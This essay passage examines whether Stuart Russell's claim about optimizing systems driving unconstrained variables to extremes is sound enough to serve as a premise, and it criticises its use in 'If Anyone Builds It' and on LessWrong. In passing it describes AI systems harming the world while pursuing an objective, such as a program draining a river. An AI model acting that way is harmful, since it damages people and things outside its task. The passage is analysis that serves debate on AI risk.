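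Both can be right about different systems. The ChatGPT example shows that an AI can have serious flaws without seeking them out, and the example with 5,000 answers shows how easily someone could add a search that does. Defenders of the classical arguments also expect any AI that can act in the world as independently and capably as people do to behave much like an agent maximizing some objective. They may be right, but that is a separate prediction about future systems, and Russell's sentence can't support it because he assumes that the system is optimizing.

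### A heuristic used as a premise

Russell has an obvious defence against most of these charges. He made the claim in a comment with a nominal limit of 500 words, and had disclaimed any proof. He also went straight on to the story of the genie in the lamp, which suggests he didn't intend the claim as a theorem. It would be pedantic to complain that such an informal remark doesn't define its terms.

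I think this defence works for the comment. If the aim is to persuade readers that a machine could do great harm without malice, one clear case is enough. The river is a clear case because readers can see why the program drains it.

The defence is much weaker when someone uses Russell's sentence as a premise. The answer in *If Anyone Builds It* is meant to show why it isn't reassuring that today's AIs misbehave only in unusual situations. Its main argument is that a superintelligent AI would have so many new options that practically every choice would be extreme. That argument concerns unfamiliar situations and doesn't depend on Russell's claim. But the footnote presents his sentence as the technical version of the point, backed by a theorem, and a reader without a mathematical background would reasonably conclude that optimization theory had settled the matter.

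The commenter on LessWrong used the claim in the same way. By calling it a straightforward result, the commenter put the burden of proof on the writer who doubted it, and the writer accepted that burden after failing to find the result in a textbook. The burden should have fallen on the commenter. A heuristic can be a good reason to look for danger in a particular system, but concluding that the danger is there requires identifying the coupling, explaining why the objective keeps rising, and giving some reason to think the system will search hard enough to find the gain.
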